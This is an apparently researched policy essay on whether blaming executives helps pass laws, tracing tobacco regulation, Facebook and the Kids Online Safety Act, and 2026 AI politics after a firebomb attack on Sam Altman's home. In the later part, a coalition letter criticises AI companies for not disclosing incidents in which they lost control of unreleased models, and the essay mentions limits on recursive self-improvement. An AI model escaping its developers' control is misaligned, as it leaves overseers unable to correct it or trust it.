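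The foundation once ran an experiment in seven communities, most of which had seen little of the campaign, randomly assigning some of them to get more commercials. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) report in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* that the extra advertising made no significant difference to smoking. This is weak evidence that blame failed, because the extra advertising barely raised the number of teenagers who remembered seeing the campaign, and seven communities are too few to detect a modest effect.

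Davis and colleagues then compared individuals and found that nonsmokers who remembered seeing many "truth" commercials had 25 percent lower odds of taking up smoking than those who remembered few. But teenagers who dislike smoking may notice such commercials more, and fewer than half of the 34,740 students stayed in the study to the end.

They made the same comparison for "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign that the tobacco industry paid for. It showed wholesome young people explaining why they didn't smoke, and blamed nobody. Students who remembered it well had 76 percent higher odds of saying they would smoke soon, though they were no more likely to start. The campaign may have done badly because a tobacco company had little reason to make its own commercials work, rather than because it blamed nobody.

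A fairer comparison is "The Real Cost", which the FDA launched in 2014. It was mostly about what cigarettes do to a teenager's teeth, skin and freedom, and it didn't target the tobacco companies. In *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017) followed 5,185 young people and found that those who had seen the most of the campaign had about 30 percent lower odds of starting to smoke. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since smoking had become much rarer by then, but a campaign can evidently work without blaming anyone.

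*Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* (Colston, Xie and colleagues, 2021), a later and more independent study, looked at students who finished high school between 2001 and 2015. Those exposed to more "truth" and state advertising at 18 were no less likely to take up smoking in the next year or two. The campaign targeted younger teenagers, so it may have worked earlier and worn off. On balance, the national campaign probably reduced teenage smoking, but by less than its backers estimated, and the effect faded when the advertising stopped.

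The evidence that blame builds support for laws is thinner. Yao, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Association between tobacco industry denormalisation beliefs and support for tobacco endgame policies*, surveyed 2,810 adults in Hong Kong. People who agreed more strongly with criticisms of tobacco manufacturers, such as that they hide harm and spread false information, were more likely to support a total ban on selling or using tobacco. The link was clearer among smokers than nonsmokers, which is encouraging for campaigners because smokers have the most to lose from a ban. But the survey can't show that these beliefs increased support, since people who already want a ban may be readier to believe the worst of the companies.

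### The law that Philip Morris wanted

In 1996 the FDA had gone ahead without Congress, declaring nicotine a drug and issuing rules to stop companies selling and advertising cigarettes to children. The companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that tobacco was perhaps the most serious threat to public health in the country, but held that Congress had never given the FDA power over it. The companies were deeply unpopular by then, but this did not help the FDA in court. A regulator that relies on public anger instead of a clear statute can have all its rules struck down in one ruling.

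In 1999 the Justice Department also brought a civil case under a law meant for organized crime. It sued the companies and their research and publicity groups, but no individuals. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. An appeals court had already ruled out the huge payment the government wanted, so the main penalty was an order to publish corrections. The companies fought over the wording until 2017.

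Congress finally gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009, with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The Senate passed it 79 to 17 and the House 307 to 97, with many Republicans in favor. Myers had helped negotiate it, this time working with Philip Morris.

Philip Morris sold about half of the cigarettes in the country. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought the bill because they thought it would help Philip Morris keep that lead, since smokers tend to stay with the brand they know when nobody can advertise much. Opponents called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Some tobacco researchers also opposed it because they thought that it would help Philip Morris and that the FDA's approval would make cigarettes seem safer than they are.

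Philip Morris already led the market when it fought the McCain bill, so self-interest doesn't fully explain why it later changed sides. Its internal papers show that managers hoped regulation would make the company look responsible again and help it in court, which a company with a good reputation wouldn't have needed. This is the best evidence in the tobacco story that blame helped to pass a law. But it supports blaming companies rather than executives, since by 2009 hardly anyone outside the industry could have named the man who ran Philip Morris.

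The Act has lasted, but not all the rules made under it have. Congress ordered the FDA to reissue its 1996 rules on sales to children, and those took effect in 2010. The Act also banned fruit and candy flavors in cigarettes and the words "light" and "mild" on packs. Courts upheld most of the Act in 2012, but that year the companies persuaded a federal appeals court to throw out the FDA's first set of graphic warning labels. They were still fighting the replacement at the start of 2025.

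Congress had left one flavor, menthol, for the FDA to decide. Philip Morris sold menthol cigarettes, and Lorillard's main brand, Newport, was a menthol. The agency proposed a ban in 2022, the Biden administration put off a decision, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025, nearly sixteen years after the Act passed.

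## Does anger at one founder become law? Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg

Tobacco companies could replace their chief executives and carry on as before, but Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has been its chief executive since 2004, and nobody can dismiss him. He holds a special class of shares that gives him about 60 percent of the votes. In 2019, roughly two-thirds of the votes cast by outside shareholders supported removing him as chairman, but the proposal failed. This control makes him a better target than Sam Altman by Gamson's test. Among AI executives, Elon Musk comes closest to having such control.

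People have been angry at Zuckerberg longer than at any AI executive. If blaming one founder could push a strong law through Congress, blaming Zuckerberg probably would have done so.

| Peak of blame | In Congress | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018: hearings on Cambridge Analytica | Privacy bills, none of which passed | California passed a privacy law that June |
| July 2019: federal privacy settlement | No new law | Facebook paid $5 billion, and Zuckerberg must sign certificates |
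| October 2021: Frances Haugen testifies | Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act | California passed a children's design law, which a court blocked |
| January 2024: Zuckerberg apologizes to parents | The Senate passed the bill, but the House didn't vote on it | Australia set a minimum age of 16 |
| 2026: juries find against Meta | The House and a Senate committee backed different bills | Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion |

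### Ten hours of questions

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. A researcher had collected the data from as many as 87 million profiles through a personality quiz that Facebook allowed on its site.

Zuckerberg testified for about ten hours over two days that April, first to 44 senators and then to a House committee. He said, "It was my mistake, and I'm sorry." When a senator asked whether he would welcome regulation, he answered, "if it's the right regulation, then yes." Facebook's share price rose 4.5 percent on the first day.

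Senators introduced several privacy bills that spring, and none became law. One difficulty was that the two parties were angry at Zuckerberg for different reasons and had no common remedy. Democrats mostly asked about privacy and Russian interference in the election, while Republicans such as Ted Cruz accused Facebook of suppressing conservative opinions.

California did better because Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was already collecting signatures for a ballot measure on privacy. Facebook had given $200,000 to the campaign against the measure, but withdrew its support for that campaign during the week of the hearings. In June the legislature passed a privacy law with no votes against it, in return for Mactaggart dropping his measure. The hearings probably weakened the opposition, but Mactaggart had started work before most people had heard of Cambridge Analytica.

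That success later got in the way of a federal law. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill would have preempted much of California's law. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, objected that it gave people less protection than the state law, and the House never voted on it.

### The fine and the signature

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, put Facebook under a privacy order in 2012. In July 2019 it announced that the company would pay $5 billion for breaking that order and would set up a privacy committee on its board. Zuckerberg has to certify every quarter that Facebook is complying with its privacy program, and every year that it is complying with the whole order. The FTC said that a false certification would expose him to civil and criminal penalties. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act put a similar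 duty on chief executives for their company's accounts.

The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who dissented, thought the agency should have been more willing to sue Zuckerberg himself. In remarks quoted by the National Law Review, she argued that naming an individual defendant, where the facts support it, can frighten other executives into obeying the law. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019) traced the violations to Facebook's advertising business, which makes money by watching what users do. He also objected that the settlement gave the company's officers and directors immunity, so he evidently saw no conflict between blaming a business model and wanting to hold its managers responsible.

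The majority answered in its statement (FTC, 2019) that the certificates already provided "accountability at the individual level". But a signed certificate helps a regulator act against an executive only if the regulator is willing to use it, and these certificates have had little visible effect. In 2023 the agency accused the company of failing to comply fully with the order, but it did not accuse Zuckerberg of signing anything false.

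Facebook evidently wanted to keep Zuckerberg out of the case. According to a Washington Post report cited by Common Dreams (2019), the Federal Trade Commission had considered making him more directly liable and fining the company tens of billions of dollars, and Facebook fiercely resisted. Shareholders later alleged that the directors had overpaid to protect him, which the directors denied. If the shareholders were right, the government got a larger fine partly by agreeing not to name Zuckerberg.

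Chopra told state attorneys general that December that "the ball really is in your court" (Brody and Larson, 2019, *FTC Democrat Tells States*). They took longer to act than he might have hoped.

### From a whistleblower to 91 votes

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), copied thousands of internal documents before she left, including research suggesting that Instagram, which the company owns, made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. In October 2021 she told a Senate subcommittee that "the buck stops with Mark", because nobody in the company could overrule him. In a television interview two days earlier, she said that no one at Facebook was malevolent and that the company's incentives were misaligned. She therefore blamed both a person and a system in the same week, as Gamson thought campaigners could.

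In February 2022, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, its senior Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA. Its central provision is a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, anxiety and compulsive use. This is the clearest link between testimony and a bill in the Facebook story. But Haugen's documents probably mattered more than her criticism of Zuckerberg, since the duty of care deals with the kind of harm the documents described.

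The bill cleared a committee in 2022 and 2023, but the full Senate did not vote on it in either year. On 31 January 2024, senators questioned Zuckerberg and the heads of TikTok, Snap, X and Discord. Parents sat behind them with photographs of children who had died after bullying, sexual extortion or drug deals online. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, pressed Zuckerberg to apologize. Zuckerberg stood up, turned around and told the parents, "I'm sorry for everything you have all been through," but he did not say that his company had caused it.

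Two weeks after Zuckerberg's apology, KOSA had enough sponsors to pass the Senate. The sponsors had just rewritten the bill, and leading LGBTQ+ groups had dropped their opposition, Feiner reports in *Kids Online Safety Act gains enough supporters to pass the Senate*. These groups had feared that conservative state attorneys general would use the duty of care against material for gay and transgender teenagers, and the new version left enforcement of that duty to the FTC. Humiliating Zuckerberg could not have answered that objection, so the apology alone probably does not explain the bill's new support.

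Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had promised parents a vote, and Feiner reports that he held one that July. The Senate passed KOSA, combined with a children's privacy bill, by 91 votes to 3. One of the three was Ron Wyden, who had asked the tobacco executives about nicotine in 1994. He was still worried about censorship and encryption.

### Why the House didn't follow

The House never voted on the Senate's bill. Gizmodo's *Despite Critic’s Warnings, Kids Online Safety Act Advances to Senate* says it died there over free speech concerns. Critics argue that a company with a legal duty to prevent anxiety or depression will delete any lawful post that might cause them, and that the First Amendment bars Congress from forcing such deletions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also expects platforms to start checking everyone's age with passports or facial scans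 to identify minors. These objections are more than an excuse, because judges have blocked several state laws on similar grounds.

Many House Republicans also blamed Zuckerberg for removing too many posts. The House Judiciary Committee spent 2023 investigating whether Meta had censored conservatives at the government's request, and nearly voted on holding him in contempt of Congress. A representative who thinks his company deletes too much has little reason to vote for a law that might make it delete more. Blaming Zuckerberg was popular in both parties, but that didn't produce agreement on whether his company should remove more posts or fewer.

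Lobbying is a second explanation. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and NetChoice, a trade group that includes Meta, has called the Senate's approach a "disastrous censorship regime". But the industry was divided, and X and Apple endorsed KOSA after its authors changed it, according to The Washington Times (2026). Only three senators voted against the bill, so lobbying alone probably didn't kill it. Lobbyists needed to persuade far fewer people in the House, though, because a handful of leaders there decide what reaches the floor.

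Those leaders are the most direct cause. Speaker Mike Johnson declined to bring the bill up in 2024, and House Republicans have tried at least three times in two years to write a version their own members and the courts would accept, according to The Washington Times. Through March 2026, House Democrats had opposed every version because each removed provisions that both parties had backed in 2024.

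Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that in June the House passed a compromise, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117, only eleven more than the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. The bill would require "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms, including sexual exploitation and drug sales, but would not impose a duty of care. Its Democratic negotiator, Frank Pallone, had secured a change to its preemption clause to let states pass stricter laws.

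Blumenthal and Blackburn called the House's KIDS Act "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the House bill would let companies get lawsuits against them thrown out, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). On 5 August the committee approved KOSA, with the duty of care, by voice vote and sent it to the full Senate. Hagen (2026) pointed out in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the chambers would still have to reconcile their bills. KOSA still isn't law nearly five years after its introduction.

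In June the White House offered to support KOSA and other measures in exchange for blocking state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). People who want both children's online safety and state AI rules would have to give up one to get the other. Neither this offer nor the argument about the duty of care has anything to do with what Zuckerberg did. Anger at him helped bring children's online safety before Congress, but it did not help decide these questions.

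### The laws that did pass

Congress has passed narrower laws. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Its best-known advocates were Melania Trump, the president's wife, and teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. Meta supported it. Free speech groups objected to this law too, but it covers a specific kind of image, which is much easier to define than a harmful design.

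States have gone further. In 2022, a year after Haugen's testimony, California passed a law on the design of online services that children use. NetChoice sued, and a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect. Other states have passed laws that require age checks or parental consent, or that limit recommendation feeds, with mixed results in court.

Australia went furthest when its parliament passed a bill in November 2024 barring children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social media platforms, little more than a week after the government introduced it. Platforms that don't take reasonable steps face fines of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. The limit took effect in December 2025. A headline in The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026) links to a report that Australia will sue Facebook and TikTok over alleged breaches.

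Bereaved parents campaigned for the Australian law, with loud support from Rupert Murdoch's newspapers. The papers had their own reason to dislike Meta, which had announced that it would stop paying Australian publishers for news. Zuckerberg was therefore an available villain, but the campaign demanded a minimum age for users rather than action against him. Australia has no First Amendment, and its government controls the lower house of parliament, so the comparison can't show that its campaigners chose a better target than Americans did.

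### Suing the founder himself

Courts have been less willing than senators to hold Zuckerberg personally responsible. New Mexico named him as a defendant when it sued Meta in 2023 over child exploitation on its platforms, and a state judge removed him from the case the next year. In 2024 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed families' claims that he was personally liable for concealing dangers to children that he knew about. She held that controlling a company doesn't by itself make an executive liable for what it conceals, and that the families hadn't shown he took part in the concealment.

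Meta's shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders for $8 billion to recover the cost of the privacy scandal, including the FTC's fine. The case settled in July 2025 as the second day of the trial was due to start, according to NewsNation's *Settlement reached in investors’ lawsuit against Zuckerberg, other Meta leaders*, so Zuckerberg never had to testify. The $190 million amount became public later. Because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, the money goes to Meta, in which Zuckerberg is the largest individual shareholder.

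These cases suggest that personal liability needs a statute that sets out the executive's duty in advance. Without one, lawyers have to prove what one person knew and did inside a company of tens of thousands. AI executives who publicly describe the dangers would make it easier to prove what they knew, but not what they did.

### What the juries did

Four cases against Meta in 2026 produced more money, and more changes to its products, than eight years of hearings:

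| Case | Result | Zuckerberg's part |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman, in Los Angeles | $6 million from Meta and Google, March | Testified |
| New Mexico, on child safety | $375 million in March, later $942 million in all | Judge had removed him as a defendant |
| States, in Oakland | Proposed settlement of up to $17 billion, August | Settlement came before he testified |
| New Mexico, on Cambridge Analytica | $25 billion, October | Jury judged statements by the company and its leaders |

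The Los Angeles jury did not believe Zuckerberg, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. Mark Lanier, the plaintiff's lawyer, says he won by putting a well-prepared witness off his guard. The case is the best argument from 2026 for focusing on a founder, since jurors can judge a person's honesty more easily than a company's. Meta has appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). In May, TikTok, Snap, YouTube and then Meta avoided a jury trial by settling with a Kentucky school district, weeks before its case was due to test some 1,200 similar claims (Fortune, 2026).

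New Mexico's first case shows that a state can win against Meta without a judgment against Zuckerberg himself. Newsday (2026) reported that the jury found Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, Meta must also pay $567 million for youth mental health on top of the jury's penalty and make five years of court-supervised changes, including age verification.

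The states' settlement would require more changes to the design of the products. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., hidden like counts, and an independent auditor who can take concerns to the attorneys general. Only a parent could lift the time limits. The coalition included Republicans from Tennessee and Kentucky. The court still has to approve the deal.

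If other social media platforms accept terms similar to Meta's, its daily limit falls to one hour and the block at night gets longer. Meta would also pay another $5 billion on top of a minimum of $12.1 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Meta fears losing teenagers to TikTok, and it has agreed to do more if TikTok does too. This should interest AI campaigners, since protesters have asked AI executives for the same kind of promise about a pause. Rossini (2026), in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, is less impressed and sees the deal as a small cost that also puts pressure on Meta's rivals. Philip Morris's competitors suspected it of something similar when it supported federal tobacco regulation.

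New Mexico and Florida refused to sign the settlement. New Mexico then won its second case, over Cambridge Analytica. The Straits Times reports that jurors found 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leadership misleading, and counted more than 43 million violations. The judge thought the law could justify a penalty above $219 billion but reduced it to $25 billion. Six of the states that settled will share $459.2 million for their Cambridge Analytica claims. Minnesota also did well by staying out of the 1997 tobacco deal, but New Mexico hasn't been paid yet and Meta is appealing. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times doubted that the penalty would affect the value of a company worth nearly $2 trillion.

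Lawsuits don't need the Speaker's permission, but they depend on existing laws and on harm that has already happened. Attorneys general could use consumer protection law against an AI company that lied about its safety tests. They would have trouble using it against one that took a terrible risk without lying about it.

### The villain and the parents

It's hard to find a bill that lost out because Congress was shouting at Zuckerberg, though some critics of the hearings think members enjoyed the shouting and neglected to legislate. The senators who led Haugen's hearing wrote KOSA within months and have revised it repeatedly, and the House has written its own versions. The shouting may have given other members an easy way to look tough, but nobody can measure that effect. A better criticism is that it didn't help Congress define a duty that would survive in court or decide what states could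 still do, which were the hard parts. The hearings did keep the subject in the news between attempts to pass a bill, which is necessary when the effort takes five years.

Parents did more of the steady lobbying. Maurine Molak, whose teenage son David killed himself in 2016 after classmates bullied him online, was on her 14th trip to Congress in December 2024, according to a Verge article republished by techyes (2024). Schumer made his promise to parents, and Blumenthal and Blackburn credited "heartbroken parents" when the committee approved KOSA (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage*, 2026). The two senators blamed "Big Tech" and did not mention Zuckerberg there. Republicans and Democrats who disagree about whether Zuckerberg censors conservatives can both meet with a mother whose child has died. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement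 with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, likewise attributes the settlement to years of pressure from advocates, families and attorneys general.

Sympathy has limits too. It didn't persuade the House in 2024, and in 2026 fifteen children's and medical groups supported the House bill while other child-safety campaigners opposed it. But the parents could make a senator explain a no vote to them in person, which anger at Zuckerberg could not do.

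AI campaigners have some witnesses like this. Parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths have testified to the Senate, and the committee that approved KOSA approved a chatbot bill in the same session, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. But a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims whose parents could testify, so campaigners for audits and shutdown powers depend more on frightening incidents and are more tempted to look for a villain.

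## Can a blamed executive still be a partner? AI politics in 2026

In September 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development, five months after a man attacked Altman's house with a firebomb. AI campaigners had to decide whether people they held responsible for the danger could help them pass a law against it. Campaigners for the Kids Online Safety Act never faced that decision with Mark Zuckerberg, because Meta's trade group fought the bill.

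### The attack on Altman's home

The official account comes from an FBI agent's affidavit, Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*. At 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told the guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. He injured nobody, and police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene.

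Police also found a three-part document that he appears to have written. The first part said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of other AI executives, board members and investors. The second was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman, in case he survived, telling him to redeem himself.

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with trying to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, which could bring 19 years to life in prison, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The U.S. attorney, Craig Missakian, said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence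 showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials (ABC News, 2026).

Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. At a hearing in July, his public defender said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Police were looking for a possible accomplice. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that they wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout.

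Some people cheered the attack online. Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, quoted comments from Instagram and TikTok such as "He's not scared enough", and KRDO, a Colorado television station, found users on X who called the attack justified. Reporters selected these comments, so the comments don't show how common the view is. Roytburg also cited a Gallup poll in which about a third of Generation Z Americans said AI made them angry, but being angry at AI doesn't mean wanting its makers dead. Alex Hanna, a researcher she interviewed, thought most of the angry people were ordinary consumers who felt let down by what companies had sold them, and had little in common with people who fear extinction from AI.

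### Blaming the people who warned

Within days, several people in the industry and the White House had assigned blame, usually to the AI safety movement. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told "the doomers" to take a serious look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, complained of irresponsible talk and said that such ideas "do have consequences". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) sets his remarks beside AI executives' own warnings about lost jobs.

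The investor Garry Tan went further in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, calling the attack the predictable endpoint of an ideology backed by billions and describing Moreno-Gama as a "PauseAI member". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, disputes that description. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though a moderator warned him about an ambiguous one. It also says he had no role in the group and never attended an event. PauseAI condemned the attack without qualification and wished Altman and his family safety. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, also condemned it.

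Some of the accusers also blamed individuals. NonZero Newsletter describes Krishnan pointing to the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Fox News had done something similar to Al Gore. When a movement's ideas are closely associated with two or three people, its opponents can single them out even if the movement itself doesn't single out anyone.

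In a blog post, Altman first suggested that journalism was to blame. Days before the attack, The New Yorker had published a long investigation that quoted people who called him "unconstrained by truth". Mother Jones (2026) called his suggestion unsubstantiated. In the same post, Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives" (quoted in Axios). He also accepted that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

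Casey Newton replied in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* that Altman had helped create the alarm. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Newton thought it strange for him to then ask the public to calm down. Newton also pointed out that Altman recommended the democratic process while OpenAI lobbied against safety bills in California and tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but readers can check the quotation and the lobbying for themselves.

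Altman's request makes much more sense if it is about threats and insults, which nobody needs in order to argue for a safety audit, than if it is about warnings of extinction, which Altman has also given. Lehane and Krishnan did not clearly separate the two, and campaigners who accepted their version would have had to give up their main reason for wanting a law.

### Did blame or fear contribute?

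The evidence points more clearly to fear of extinction than to personalized blame, although it doesn't prove that either caused the attack. The suspect's document discussed extinction at length. The Decoder (2026) reports that he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" online, a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and wrote an essay called "A Eulogy for Man". In December 2025 he posted on PauseAI's server that it was "close to midnight" and time to act.

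Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, read the attacker's posts and concluded that rhetoric about extinction had gradually radicalized him. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology. Goldman interviewed both for *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Weiss-Blatt is probably right about where the attacker got his ideas, since he described them himself. But many people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone, so the warnings can't fully explain what he did. The psychosis his lawyer described may also have contributed.

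The main evidence that personalized blame was a cause is the list of names and addresses. It shows that he held individuals responsible, but not that a campaign taught him to. No public evidence connects him to a leaflet or speech attacking Altman, and Altman is famous enough that anyone could find him without help. The New Yorker's investigation is also an unlikely cause. He had written about acting in December, and according to Maxwell's report he checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April, so he had probably planned the trip before he could have read the investigation.

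A local grievance can evidently be enough to prompt threats or violence, even when neither extinction nor a famous executive is involved. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "No data centers". The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI.

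The case most damaging to campaigners came earlier, in November 2025, when OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at its offices. Stop AI was confrontational, and that same month a member of its legal team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage. Kirchner had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence and had allegedly assaulted a colleague in the argument that followed. The group removed him, and he was still missing in April 2026. His case shows that a campaign can attract a dangerous person, and that removing him may not make anyone much safer.

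Stop AI had a similar experience with Moreno-Gama. He joined its forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and never posted there again. The rule protected the group's reputation but did not protect Altman. Agustín Covarrubias works at Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks. He told The Washington Post, in the report that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that he wouldn't blame the safety community, but that arguments about such high stakes need "an active, ongoing effort" against radicalization. This seems right, especially for a campaign that tells frightened people which man is responsible.

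### What the attack cost the coalition

At first, the attack mostly took up activists' time and embarrassed them. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, was flying to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the news broke, and reporters wanted to talk about the attack instead. She felt "really smeared". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were anxious about being linked to the attack. Leicht had warned about this kind of guilt by association.

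Allies who left are harder to find. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the coalition published in March, still lists PauseAI among its endorsers, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Blessed Mother Family Foundation. David's Legacy Foundation, which Maurine Molak's family set up after her son's death, also endorsed it, so some of the parents who lobbied Congress about Facebook are now part of the AI coalition.

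Organizations had five months to distance themselves from people who talk about extinction before Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent its letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, signed it as an individual, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his alarming forecasts. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies also signed. These groups would have been among the first to stay away if the attack had made Yudkowsky's associates untouchable.

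The letter's coalition was narrower than the declaration's in other ways. Eight of its twenty organizations, or their sister groups, had also endorsed the declaration, but no union or church signed the letter. Neither did PauseAI or ControlAI, which both campaign about human extinction. The attack may have had nothing to do with this, since teachers and actors have less reason to sign a letter about standards for advanced models than a declaration about human control of AI in general.

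Both coalitions blame companies. The letter criticizes AI companies for not being fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, but it doesn't mention Altman. A text that needs dozens of signatures tends to lose anything one signatory dislikes, so it's unclear whether naming him would have driven anyone away. But the organizers of the broadest coalitions of 2026 evidently didn't think it was worth trying.

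### The executives ask for a slower pace

In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning about the threat AI posed to humanity. On 12 September his former boss, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Within hours, Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the idea of slowing down, as Axios reported the next day.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes what Amodei proposed. His plan asks more of governments at each stage:

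- **Inspectors inside the companies.** Independent evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops so that they could watch safety practices from the inside. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its rivals. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.
- **An agreement between companies.** With help from the US and other democratic governments, the leading developers would set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, which is one reason to involve a government. Altman said the companies needn't wait for an exemption before working on safety.
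- **Agreements with rival states.** Amodei thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder. The hardest would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves.

Critics called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that the industry would get rules written for its own benefit. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, made this charge, as he had against Anthropic in October 2025. He thinks exaggerated fears would produce rules that small companies can't afford. Critics on the left, such as Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, made the same charge, but they want strict rules that don't protect the biggest companies.

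The charge is stronger against some proposals than others. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers, so the act would burden Anthropic and OpenAI much more than a start-up. A private agreement among the four leaders to limit the rate of progress is more suspicious, because it would also limit competition between them. A federal law that replaced strict state rules with weak national ones would be more suspicious too.

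The executives were less united than their statements suggested. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported on 14 September that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that these talks would let the industry police itself. On the question that mattered most to the law's content, Anthropic sided with the campaigners and OpenAI opposed them. A campaign that blamed Altman and Amodei alike would have had trouble using this disagreement.

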